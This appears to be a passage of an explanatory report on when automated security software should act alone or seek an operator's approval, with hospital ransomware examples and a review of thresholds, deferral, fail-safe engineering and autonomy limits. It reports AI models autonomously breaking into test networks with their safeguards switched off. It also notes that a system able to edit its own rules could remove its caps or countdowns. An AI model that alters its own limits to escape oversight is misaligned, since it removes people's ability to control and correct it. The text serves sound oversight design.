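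The threshold between acting and asking rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the action ends the attack. If the intruder has a second way in, acting early saves less than cn, and the threshold should be higher. The second is that the operator never rejects a correct proposal. An operator who sometimes does lets a real attack continue, which increases the expected loss from asking and lowers the threshold.

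The formula also treats every period of delay as equally harmful, which is unrealistic for ransomware. Six weeks passed between the antivirus detection at the HSE and the encryption of its systems, so waiting an hour for approval would probably have done little harm on the first day but could have been disastrous just before the encryption began. A good value for c would depend on how far the attack has got and how fast attackers move, which security companies have measured.

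### The KTH experiment with emulated water tanks

The figures of 10 for harm and 3 for a minor action come from an experiment at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained programs to defend a small industrial plant without asking anyone. The plant was emulated with software that behaves like the real equipment. It had two water tanks, two controllers that ran them, and three supervisory computers like those operators and engineers use.

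The attacker starts in the plant's office network and has to find the supervisory computers, scan one for weaknesses, break into it, study how it controls the tanks and then tamper with a tank. The defending program can't observe any of these steps. Every thirty seconds it receives six counts of the data packets crossing different parts of the network, which also carry the plant's ordinary traffic. It then either does nothing or resets one computer, one tank's process, or everything. A reset reboots the component and changes its password and network address. This shuts the attacker out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

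Le and Stadler ran the emulation for 40,000 of these thirty-second periods, or 14 days, to measure how attacks change the traffic. They estimated that they would need about 100 million measurements to relate traffic to every combination of plant state and defensive action, so they related it only to what the attacker was doing at the time.

They then chose a cost for each outcome. The defender incurs the first four costs in every period the condition lasts, and the others once per reset.

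| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per period |
| Reset one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank's process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

For comparison, Le and Stadler wrote a simple threshold rule. It multiplies the probability of each condition by its cost per period and resets the component if the result exceeds the cost of a reset. A corrupted tank costs 10 per period and a reset costs 3, so the rule resets a tank once the probability that it is corrupted exceeds 0.3.

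That is ten times the 0.03 in the illustration above, with the same costs, because the KTH rule compares the cost of a reset with the harm from one thirty-second period, while the illustration counts ten periods of waiting for an operator. Because of this short horizon, the KTH rule leaves an attacker in place who has certainly broken into a supervisory computer but hasn't yet learned how to control the tanks. The expected cost at that stage is 1.5, less than the 2 for a reset, although the attacker's next steps will be much more costly.

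The trained programs could avoid this mistake because they learned to minimise the total cost over 100 periods, or fifty minutes. Le and Stadler used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation many times and gradually favours those that lead to lower costs. Two programs used packet counts directly, one the latest set and the other the latest four. A third kept 500 guesses about the state of the plant, updated them every period and based its decisions on the resulting probabilities. Training took about an hour on an ordinary laptop processor.

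Le and Stadler tested the programs against three simulated attackers. One attacked the tanks directly, one explored the network first, and one avoided components that the defender had recently reset. The program with 500 guesses had the lowest costs against all three. In simulation, it consistently did better than the threshold rule and nearly as well as a program with full information about the attack. The program that used four sets of packet counts tended to do worse than the one that used a single set. Because the simulation was simplified, Le and Stadler also ran the trained programs in the emulated plant, twenty times against each attacker. The best program's costs were higher there, but still lower than those of the other two.

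This is good evidence that a program can infer a hidden attack from rough traffic data and time its responses sensibly. It is weaker evidence about defending a real plant, partly because the best program updates its guesses using a model of how its attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. A real defender doesn't have a description of the intruder. Le and Stadler also did not study how well their model carries over to other attacks or other plants.

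Le and Stadler also left operational safety to future work. Their cost table assigns 3 to every tank reset, whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. A water company would have to forbid some resets at certain times, however likely an attack was, and the best policy under those limits could be quite different. They plan to include safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed.

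In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a thesis from the same KTH group, Hammar (2024) proved that a threshold rule is the best strategy in one model of intrusion. The defender takes a defensive action once the probability of an intrusion passes a certain level. If the number of actions is limited, that level stays the same or rises as fewer remain, so it makes sense to take the first action on fairly weak evidence and save the last for a more certain attack. In Hammar's simulations, a method that learned several thresholds did better than a standard method with a single threshold of 0.75.

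The proof assumes that the attacker follows a fixed strategy and the defender chooses only when to act, not which action to take. Later chapters of the thesis address both restrictions. Neither Hammar's defender nor Le and Stadler's can ask an operator, so their thresholds separate acting from waiting.

### Comparing a person with a machine

Before these programs existed, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used expected-value analysis to decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. This analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It requires estimates of how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. The better choice is the one with the higher expected value.

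Suppose a monitoring program misses 1% of real failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases, while an operator misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of normal cases. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the two do equally well when about one case in a thousand is a real failure. The program is better when failures are more common than that, because it misses fewer of them, and the operator is better when they are rarer, because nearly all cases are then normal and the program's false alarms add up. The best choice can therefore change with the base rate, the share of real failures among all cases, even if the error rates of the program and the operator stay the same.

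Sheridan and Parasuraman's method compares how well a person and a machine detect failures, whereas a gating rule usually applies after software has detected something. They note that the method can also compare modes of automation. The miss and false-alarm rates for recommendation mode must then be those of the operator and the software working together. An operator who is careful when working alone may approve the software's wrong recommendations, so a hospital can't simply reuse rates from staff who worked without the software.

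*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies similar reasoning to a choice among three options. Horvitz's program, LookOut, estimated from a user's email the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the harms and benefits, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. The probability threshold between acting and doing nothing is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. The threshold for isolating a workstation has the same form, but the harm comes from mistakes an operator would prevent and the benefit comes from avoiding delay.

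LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since a user could close an unwanted calendar in a second. But Horvitz's principle that a program should do less, and do it correctly, under uncertainty also applies well to hospitals. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. Similarly, security software that can't determine whether a workstation is infected could block one suspicious connection instead of isolating the machine.

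### Learning when to defer to a person

Machine learning researchers have tried to use data to learn which cases a program should decide alone and which it should hand to a human expert. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing this approach, called learning to defer, in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the training of such systems a firmer mathematical basis.

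*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The program should defer to a person if the person's chance of being right about the case is higher than the program's confidence in its own best answer. If a program is 80% sure that a workstation has ransomware, it should defer to analysts who are right about such cases 90% of the time, but decide alone if they are right only 70% of the time. A hospital would need to weight each mistake by the harm it does, since missing ransomware and disconnecting a healthy workstation aren't equally bad.

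Unlike a program that recommends, one that defers offers no answer of its own, so the person is in much the same position as an operator in alert-only mode. That can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the program has one clue and the expert has another. Some cases need both clues, so even a perfect rule for choosing which of the two should answer can't solve every case. On the intensive-care ward, the software has the record of files being renamed, and the analyst can find out about the technician's maintenance script. Recommendation mode lets the analyst combine the two, but the analyst may accept the recommendation without checking.

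All of this assumes that an expert is available. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes deferring to a person, whose performance researchers usually model explicitly, from abstaining, where the system falls back on a default or withholds its action. If no analyst is on duty at three in the morning, a rule that asks one merely abstains. A hospital that estimates its analysts' accuracy from the day shift could therefore defer many urgent cases at night when nobody is there to review them.

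Another difficulty is deciding when to rely on the person. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the component that makes this choice must be accurate enough to identify the cases where the person does better. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the more detailed the component has to be. In the extreme, it would need so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert might become unnecessary.

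If the person relies on information that the program can't observe, even the best possible component will usually make some wrong choices. For example, an analyst might be right 99% of the time on nights when the maintenance team has sent its schedule and 60% of the time on other nights. If both kinds of night are equally common and the program can't tell them apart, the analyst appears to be right about 80% of the time. A program that is 85% confident would then always decide alone, even on nights when the analyst would almost certainly have been right. Giving the program the maintenance schedule would fix this mistake, but other information, such as a nurse's knowledge that a patient is unstable, may be much harder to supply.

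Even an accurate human answer is useful only if it could change what the software does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from switching to a better action after hearing the answer. For example, an analyst might know a lot about an address that nobody in the hospital has ever used, but asking has no value if blocking the address would be reasonable whatever the analyst said.

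Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists and a computer program had both assessed for five conditions. They changed only the value assigned to correct decisions. When correctly treating a sick patient and correctly leaving a healthy one alone were worth the same, the cases where a radiologist added the most information tended to be those where asking could improve the decision. When correctly leaving a healthy patient alone was worth five times as much, treatment required a probability of disease above five in six, which the program's estimates rarely came near. On average, asking then had no estimated value in 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the program disagreed most.

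A hospital with one analyst on duty could use the estimated value of asking to decide which alerts deserve a phone call. In the version of Shah and colleagues' study with equal values, picking cases this way beat picking those closest to the threshold, whether the radiologists could review 5% of the images or half of them. In the version that favoured leaving patients alone, the two methods did about equally well, because hardly any reviews could change a decision. The study used past X-ray readings, so it didn't measure whether doctors would have followed the revised decisions or what the reviews would have cost.

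### Wrong probabilities and guessed costs

Each of these rules compares a probability with a threshold, so an error in either can make the software choose the wrong mode. The probability needs to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the alerts the software rates as 80% likely to be attacks are real. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 80% to alerts on intensive-care workstations, but only half of those alerts are real. With R at 300, cn at 100 and an operator who makes no mistakes, the threshold is 0.75, so the software acts alone at a cost of 300. At the true probability of 0.5, asking would have cost 200.

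A detector can be well calibrated on average and still be unreliable for particular kinds of machine. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that calibration always refers to some grouping of cases. If all cases are grouped together, a detector could be perfectly calibrated across the hospital by giving every alert the same probability, equal to the overall share of alerts that are real attacks, but this would be useless for deciding about any one machine. A better detector might be accurate for office computers but much too confident about intensive-care workstations, where technicians run unusual scripts at night. The vendor's overall figures would hardly show the problem if most of the customer's computers were in offices.

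Hospitals will struggle to check for themselves whether the system's confidence scores are well calibrated, because they have too few cases. If the system assigns 80% confidence to ten alerts on intensive-care workstations, about eight should be real attacks. With a true rate of 60%, the expected number would be six, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A hospital may wait years for ten such alerts. Past data may also be a poor guide to the next attack, because intruders change their methods.

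Staff may also not notice when a detector becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* re-analyses an experiment in which 60 people used a decision aid whose reliability could drop by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. People were less likely to report the small drops if the aid had started out 90% reliable than if it had started at 75%. A detector with a good record could therefore be left to act alone for some time after it has become too unreliable to do so.

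In a simulation, Shah and colleagues tested how much a calibration error can matter. They shifted the program's probabilities by enough to turn 50% into 73% or 27%. With the original estimates, their method never recommended asking a person when the answer couldn't help, but with the shifted ones it did so in about half of such cases. In a second simulation, where one safe action was always best, the same shift in the program's probabilities did no harm, because an error does damage only if it moves an estimate across a threshold. Shifting the estimates that included the human answer, however, produced false recommendations in 23% to 40% of cases.

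The costs are often less certain than the probabilities. The harm of an interrupted medication chart and the harm of stolen patient records have no common unit, and the KTH researchers chose their figures of 10 and 3 themselves. Two sensible members of a hospital committee could easily disagree tenfold about the cost of an action. In the illustration, raising that cost from 30 to 300 moves the threshold from 0.23 to 0.75.

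Shah and colleagues also tested the effect of using the wrong values on the X-rays. They selected images for human review as if treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone were equally valuable, then scored the results as if treating the sick patient was worth five times as much. When the radiologists could review up to a fifth of the images, this selection had no images in common with the one based on the right values. The average score was 0.89 instead of 0.96 when they reviewed a fifth, and 0.98 instead of 1.18 when they reviewed half. Both selections used the same probabilities, so better calibration wouldn't have closed the gap.

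A hospital can still use a threshold if it works out how far its guesses could be wrong. Suppose the software is 80% sure of an attack and could block one outside address, with the harm of blocking it rated at 3. Even if the true harm is ten times higher, the threshold is only 0.23, and the software should go ahead. For isolating the intensive-care workstation, the threshold is 0.75 if the harm is 300, so the software should act alone, but 0.86 if the harm is 600, so it should ask. The decision then depends on how bad it is for the ward to lose its charts for an hour, which the nurses and doctors can judge better than the security team.

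## Actions the system takes alone and the limits placed on them

For more than a century, engineers have let machines act without human approval, often where a mistake could kill someone. They can usually show what triggers such a machine, how fast it responds and how often it fails. Security software that isolates a workstation has a much weaker record, so the people who install it have to limit what it can do.

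### Machines that have long acted without asking

A chemical plant's safety shutdown system is separate from the controls that run the process day to day. Suppose the pressure in a reactor must stay below 12 bar. A dedicated controller monitors a pressure sensor and cuts the power to a valve if the pressure is too high. A spring then closes the valve. A broken wire also cuts the power, so this fault stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. The sequence typically takes a few seconds, and engineers calculate for each hazard whether that is fast enough.

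Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, engineers set a limit on how often each shutdown function may fail when needed, and must then show that the equipment meets it. The least strict of the four levels allows between one failure in ten demands and one in a hundred, and each further level is ten times stricter. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every T years, the chance that it fails when needed is about λT/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. A valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average fails about once in a hundred demands if tested yearly, and about once in two hundred if tested every six months.

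Protective relays on the power grid are faster. A common type waits before opening the circuit breaker, and the wait gets shorter as the current rises. One standard curve gives the delay in seconds as

t = 0.14k / ((I/S)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, S is the relay's setting and k is a multiplier that engineers choose. With k at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second at twice the set current and after 0.3 seconds at ten times. Engineers stagger these delays so that the relay nearest the fault trips first and fewer customers lose power. On high-voltage lines, faster relays and their breakers usually clear a fault within about a tenth of a second. Technicians test a relay by feeding it known currents and timing its response. NERC requires this at least every six years for most relays, or every twelve for digital ones that monitor themselves.

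The simplest automatic insulin pumps stop insulin when a glucose reading falls to a set threshold. A sensor under the skin typically sends a reading every five minutes. In a three-month trial with 247 people who had type 1 diabetes (Bergenstal and colleagues, 2013), automatic suspension reduced exposure to low glucose at night, a measure that combines how low glucose fell and for how long, by 37.5% without worsening long-term glucose control. If the wearer doesn't respond, the pump restarts insulin after two hours, because going without insulin is also dangerous.

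IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves. Manufacturers must examine how the controller behaves with different patients and when something disturbs the measurement. They must also provide a fallback mode, which for an insulin pump can be the steady background dose that a clinician programmed.

### Why a learned model does not inherit this record

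The shutdown valve, the relay and the simple pump each respond to a physical quantity closely tied to the harm the device is meant to prevent. A learned intrusion detector responds to patterns that accompanied attacks in its training data, and a technician's maintenance script can produce some of the same patterns.

The testing method doesn't suit a model either. The formula λT/2 describes parts that break at a steady rate, but a model's mistakes are present from installation and recur whenever similar data arrive. Technicians who run the same simulated attack every month will see the same correct response each time and learn nothing about how the model would respond to a different attack.

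Showing with 95% confidence that a detection model misses fewer than one in a hundred attacks would take about 300 test attacks in a row without a miss. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000. These figures hold only if the test attacks are a fair sample of future ones, and intruders choose their methods partly to avoid detection. When the vendor retrains the model, some of the evidence no longer applies. A plant that changes its shutdown logic has to analyse the change and test again, but security vendors may update their detectors every day.

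The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, recommends against using AI for fault correction at every safety level above the lowest. This table entry is narrow and old, and it doesn't settle whether a modern model could ever qualify.

Isolating an intensive-care workstation is also harder to justify than closing the reactor's valve. Closing the valve puts the plant in a state that engineers have already analysed and found safe, whereas isolating the workstation may be safe at one moment and dangerous an hour later.

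Plants can avoid much of the risk of letting an AI system act alone by leaving their existing safety equipment in place. An AI model may set a reactor's temperature, provided the shutdown system has its own sensor and valve and the model can't change either. Automated security responses rarely have a similar independent device to stop them when they are wrong.

### How fast AI attackers move

The main argument for automatic action despite these gaps is speed. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory. The models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control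 network in just over 16 minutes.

If the software detected such an attack early, an analyst could still stop it by answering in five minutes, but not in twenty.

Booz Allen also puts the average breakout time in 2025, the time intruders take to spread from the first machine, at under 30 minutes, according to ExecutiveBiz. The firm contrasts this with security teams that take days to fix an incident and weeks to install patches. This comparison overstates how slow defenders have to be, because they can isolate a machine much faster than they can repair it.

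*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, concluded that the most advanced AI had "crossed into autonomous cyber operations". Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it benefits if customers believe that people are too slow. It tested 18 models, and only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Adding a cheap piece of supporting software then eliminated the difference between the models. Defenders therefore can't assume that only attackers with the best model will be this capable.

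*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, describes tests on a simulated company network with strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

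AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 points out that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In July, AISI had noted that its test networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Real attackers have to avoid being noticed, which usually slows them down.

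An analyst can read an alert, call the ward and approve a cut-off within five hours, so AISI's result is weak evidence that human approval is too slow for any one attack. The price may be the bigger problem, because at $50 a run attackers can afford to try many hospitals, or one hospital many times. If twenty proposals reach one analyst together and each takes five minutes, the analyst will not finish the last one for an hour and forty minutes.

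### Pre-authorised actions and protected lists

Software can act quickly within limits that people set beforehand. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) call such a set of limits an autonomy envelope. They propose it as a policy for power grids and haven't tested it. The following invented example applies the idea to the intensive-care workstation and adds a few limits from other designs.

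| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Pre-authorised action | Disconnect the workstation if the software detects both password theft and bulk renaming of files within ten minutes |
| Protected list | Never disconnect the infusion-pump server or the last working computer on a ward |
| Expiry | Reconnect after 20 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation |
| Rollback | Reconnect earlier if the signs turn out to be harmless |
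| Cap | Disconnect at most three workstations an hour without approval |
| Countdown | Warn the user for 60 seconds, and allow one postponement of five minutes |
| Fallback | Use the paper charts that the ward prints every hour |

A pre-authorised action needs precise conditions. If a hospital approves "responding to ransomware", it has approved whatever the vendor includes in that phrase. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that software could, for example, automatically isolate part of a network, reroute control traffic, limit the flow of traffic or deceive the attacker. But they also list deception among the actions that should trigger escalation to a person, so an engineer following the paper would have to decide which they meant.

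Protected lists name what the software must leave alone. The software should check the list again just before it acts, because staff may have recently added a machine, for instance after moving a patient's monitoring to it. The system for school and university networks makes this second check.

A list of addresses can still fail to prevent indirect harm. If the software shuts down a network switch, every device connected through it goes offline, including those on the list. Yazdinejad and colleagues sensibly apply their ban to effects as well as assets. Their software is allowed to filter traffic around a substation, but not to change the settings of protective relays or the safety logic in a controller. To enforce such a ban, the software would need an accurate record of which assets depend on which others.

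The limits allow an exception under "emergency authority". A hospital would have to name the person who holds that authority overnight. If it names nobody, staff may never use the exception, or may use it to justify any action.

### Expiry and rollback

An expiry time limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. Yazdinejad and colleagues would end each automatic action after a fixed period unless a person renews it, much as the insulin pump restarts after two hours. Defender's automatic isolation has a time limit too.

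An expiry can also end a correct action. If the analyst is busy, the hospital reconnects an infected workstation after 20 minutes and the attack continues. A hospital could reduce this risk by switching to partial isolation when full isolation expires, so that the workstation can reach the medication charts but nothing else.

Rollback reverses an action when new evidence arrives. In *Uncertainty-Parameterized Adaptive Isolation for Critical Infrastructure Vulnerability Management*, Rajraji (2026) proposes GUARDIAN, a system that isolates machines with known security flaws and later lifts the isolation. It can act before anyone has detected an attack. Rajraji justifies this by arguing that organisations need more than 50 hours of coordination to assess and respond to a single flaw, while attackers exploit flaws within 24 hours.

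GUARDIAN uses six different machine-learning models, and the amount by which they disagree sets how strict the isolation is and how long it lasts. It measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

disagreement = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast)

Here H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose the six models estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. If all six estimates are 70%, the disagreement is zero. If three are 90% and three are 10%, the disagreement is about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

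Rajraji tested the models on 279,056 published flaws. None exceeded 69.3% in balanced accuracy, which gives each class of flaw equal weight. Rajraji attributes this to information missing from the standard descriptions of flaws. Accuracy fell reliably as disagreement between the models rose, with a rank correlation of −0.92, so disagreement is a useful warning. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because six models that each output 50% agree perfectly while giving no useful information, and models trained on the same incomplete descriptions may make the same mistake.

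Rajraji then simulated 6,000 attacks on a water utility. Isolation reduced the risk by 56% to 94%, depending on how strict it was. When GUARDIAN combined several signals to decide when to lift an isolation, it handled 92% of rollbacks correctly and carried out 1.6% too early. The low rate of early rollbacks is encouraging, since they expose machines that attackers can still exploit. But the attacks were simulated, and a real utility would also have to account for how each isolation affected its pumps and treatment.

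Rajraji surveyed 15 practitioners at a regional healthcare facility, not a water utility. Twelve (80%) said they would advocate adopting GUARDIAN, and nine (60%) said they would not trust it in fully automatic mode, so at least six held both views. The sample is far too small to show what hospital staff in general think, but the responses fit Rajraji's conclusion that an organisation should start GUARDIAN in an advisory role and automate it in stages.

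### Caps, countdowns and suppressed responses

A cap stops the software after it has acted on a certain number of devices. Yazdinejad and colleagues get a similar effect by escalating to a person when software widens a block. Caps matter because mistakes by the same software tend to happen together. Suppose a hospital has 500 workstations and each has a 1% chance of being isolated by mistake this year. If the mistakes are independent, the hospital can expect about five, spread over the year, and can cope with them. If they all depend on one faulty update, the average is still five, but there is a 1% chance of losing all 500 workstations at once, which the hospital can't cope with.

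Attackers may also deliberately provoke automatic containment to make an organisation cut off its own machines, and a cap limits that damage as well.

But fast-moving ransomware also affects many machines at once, so the cap may stop the software when the hospital needs it most. A limit for each ward is better than one for the whole hospital, because the software could then isolate thirty infected computers across thirty wards and still leave every ward with a working computer.

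A countdown before an automatic action gives the operator a chance to object. The most detailed example is OpPic, TNO's demonstration program for steering a vehicle. Its primary component builds the display from many data sources, while a simpler alternate uses less data and is less exposed to attack. The software periodically restarts each component from a clean copy. Before restarting the primary, it shows a countdown so that the user can switch to the alternate without losing sight of the route. Finner and colleagues let the user postpone the restart, but not indefinitely, because a busy crew could then leave malware running for a whole voyage.

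Each of the software's rules has an event, a condition and an action. For example, if the alternate's restart timer runs out (event) while the user is steering by the primary (condition), the software restarts the alternate (action). If the user is already steering by the alternate, the software postpones the restart. The user has probably stopped using the primary because it is unreliable, so restarting the alternate could leave the vehicle with no usable display.

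Finner and colleagues also want software to suppress a response when continuing the mission matters more than stopping the infection. They compare this to an antelope whose immune system becomes less active while it runs from a lion. Either a rule or a person could trigger the suppression. In intensive care, a nurse could press a button during a resuscitation to keep the workstation online for the next fifteen minutes. The software should still be allowed to take narrower actions in that time, such as blocking the attacker's address, because otherwise an intruder could wait for an emergency and attack without facing any automated response.

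OpPic is an illustration, and Finner and colleagues did not measure how people react to its countdown. A nurse who sees such a countdown several times a week may start to postpone it without reading it.

At the highest of the three autonomy levels that Finner and colleagues describe, the system makes high-stakes decisions alone and may change its own configuration and rules. This is a problem for every limit in this section, because a system that can edit its rules can also remove a cap or shorten a countdown. If a hospital uses that level, it should store the limits somewhere the software can't change them.

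### Escalation and fallback

Some situations fall outside what people approved in advance. Yazdinejad and colleagues want the software to hand over to a person if any one of four conditions holds:

- The action has lasted longer than its time limit.
- The software's confidence is below a set level.
- The risk is above a set level.
- The effects on other organisations are above a set level.

Any one condition is enough to send an action to a person, so false escalations add up. If each condition is wrongly met 5% of the time, independently of the others, nearly one action in five will be escalated without good reason. Yazdinejad and colleagues want operators to track both false and missed escalations but don't suggest an acceptable rate.

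Once a condition is met, the software either requests authorisation or switches to a safe mode that permits fewer actions. On a night with no analyst on duty, only the safe mode is useful, because nobody is there to give authorisation.

The software also needs a fallback for its own failures. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose switching the system to a predefined mode if the sensors fail, the software breaks one of its limits, or its confidence drops. For the insulin pump, that mode is a steady dose. A ward would probably switch to paper, which works only if staff can still run the ward that way.

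### The dispute over autonomous cyber defence

Researchers disagree about how far such limits can replace a person's approval. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from the research centres CETaS in London and CSET in Washington, argues for programs that learn to defend networks by themselves. It says that an agent loses its advantage in speed if it waits for approval at every step.

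Russia released the HermeticWiper malware in Ukraine the night before its invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed it within hours and shared the means to identify it, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Nobody had acted on those machines in time, so better detection would not have helped these later victims much.

But the report also gives good reasons for caution. An agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system could achieve it by switching them all off. The agent that won one leading competition chose among just 36 possible actions, and agents of this kind struggled when the simulated network changed slightly. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. They also doubted that people are always too slow to respond, since copying large files takes time and even an automated attacker may move slowly to avoid detection.

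AISI's tests show that the AI models of 2026 are far more capable than those agents, but skill at attacking doesn't prove skill at defending. An attacker needs only one route into a network and may not care if a server crashes on the way, but a defender who crashes the same server may cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

Yazdinejad and colleagues go further than Lohn and colleagues, arguing that laws and guidelines wrongly assume a person is present when a system takes an important action. When a system acts at machine speed, they argue, people can exercise control only before it acts, by designing its limits, and afterwards, by examining the records. Their example is a smart grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures.

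That example combines electrical faults with intrusions. Faults spread in milliseconds, and relays already handle them. Intruders are slower, and even the AI in Booz Allen's laboratory needed 16 minutes to reach the control network. Milliseconds matter again at the end, when the intruder sends a command to open a breaker. This is a strong argument for blocking that command automatically, but a much weaker one for isolating the whole substation before a person has checked for an intrusion.

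The main disagreement is whether approving actions in advance counts as human control. With an insulin pump it clearly can, because the clinician knows exactly what the pump will do at each reading. Yazdinejad and colleagues, however, define an agentic system as one that chooses among several permitted responses according to the situation. The people who approved those responses have not approved the system's choice among them. Two permitted actions can also do harm together, for instance if the software blocks one data connection to a substation and reroutes the other through a link that is down for maintenance.

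When a system acting alone makes a bad decision, it may be unclear who is responsible. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that responsibility would be spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners, and they want records that outsiders can check. Lohn and colleagues want logs of every decision and a way for people to redirect or stop the agent. Records would help investigators afterwards but can't prevent the first bad decision.

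In practice, the two papers would permit similar actions today. Lohn and colleagues would give an agent more or less freedom depending on how complex the action is and how much harm a mistake could cause. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that current grid systems mostly limit automatic responses to actions on the network and leave physical switching to people. Better tests could narrow the remaining disagreement. Lohn and colleagues called for more realistic test environments for agents, and in July 2026 the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office announced one for power systems and OT, called Stormbreaker (CESER, 2026).

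### When an automatic action goes wrong in many places at once

On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio opened the Sammis–Star power line although the line had no short circuit. Other lines had already failed, and the relay registered the combination of heavy current and low voltage as a distant fault. Opening the line shifted its load onto other lines, whose relays then opened them too. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Many of those relays operated as they were set to, each protecting its own line without information about what the others were doing.

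The CrowdStrike outage began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the company sent a faulty file to its security software. The software runs deep inside Windows and automatically receives files describing new kinds of attack. It expected 20 inputs, but this file called for a 21st, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the error because they never made the software read the 21st input.

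Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The outage is a close precedent for automated responses, even though no AI model triggered it and no attacker was involved. Hospitals and airlines had given one supplier's software the power to stop their computers, and it stopped them all within about an hour.

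CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but those already crashing couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file, and it took about ten days to restore roughly 99% of the affected computers. Software that isolates a machine can cause the same problem if the command to reconnect has to travel over the connection that the software cut. Isolation tools therefore usually keep one channel open to the security team, and a hospital should test that channel before it allows any automatic isolation.

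CrowdStrike has since started sending these files to small groups of machines first, and lets customers delay them. A hospital could install each update on its billing computers a day before installing it in intensive care. If the update crashed the billing computers, intensive care would still have its patient charts. However, the delay would leave intensive care unprotected for a day against any new attack the update covers.

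## How a recommendation reaches an operator and is approved

In recommendation mode, the software has to get a proposal to an operator who can judge it, and then carry out the operator's decision. This invented record follows one proposal about the intensive-care workstation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:02 | The software detects password theft and bulk renaming of files |
| 03:03 | It gathers evidence: the programs involved, the account that started them, and any similar signs on other machines |
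| 03:04 | It proposes isolating the workstation and gives an 80% chance that the attack is real. Expected side effect: nurses lose their charts on this machine, but the one at the next desk still works |
| 03:04 | It notifies the analyst on duty, who has until 03:24 to answer |
| 03:10 | The analyst rings the ward, learns that no technician is working there, and approves |
| 03:11 | The software checks that the signs of attack are still present and the second workstation still works, then sends the isolation command |
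| 03:12 | It confirms that the workstation has stopped exchanging data with the rest of the hospital |

Microsoft Defender presents its proposals as cards. According to Microsoft, each card gives the recommended action, the device or account it applies to and the reason. Microsoft doesn't list the side effect on the ward, so a hospital would have to supply it from its own criticality ratings. Some cards also include a prewritten message to the user, whose reply could quickly reveal that a maintenance script caused the activity. But an intruder who controls the user's account may reply instead, so a phone call to the ward is safer.

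The second check is needed because the proposal describes the ward as it was at 03:04. If the neighbouring workstation has crashed since then, the approved action would now leave the ward without a working computer, so the software should return the proposal to the analyst with the new information.

### Why approval and execution need separate records

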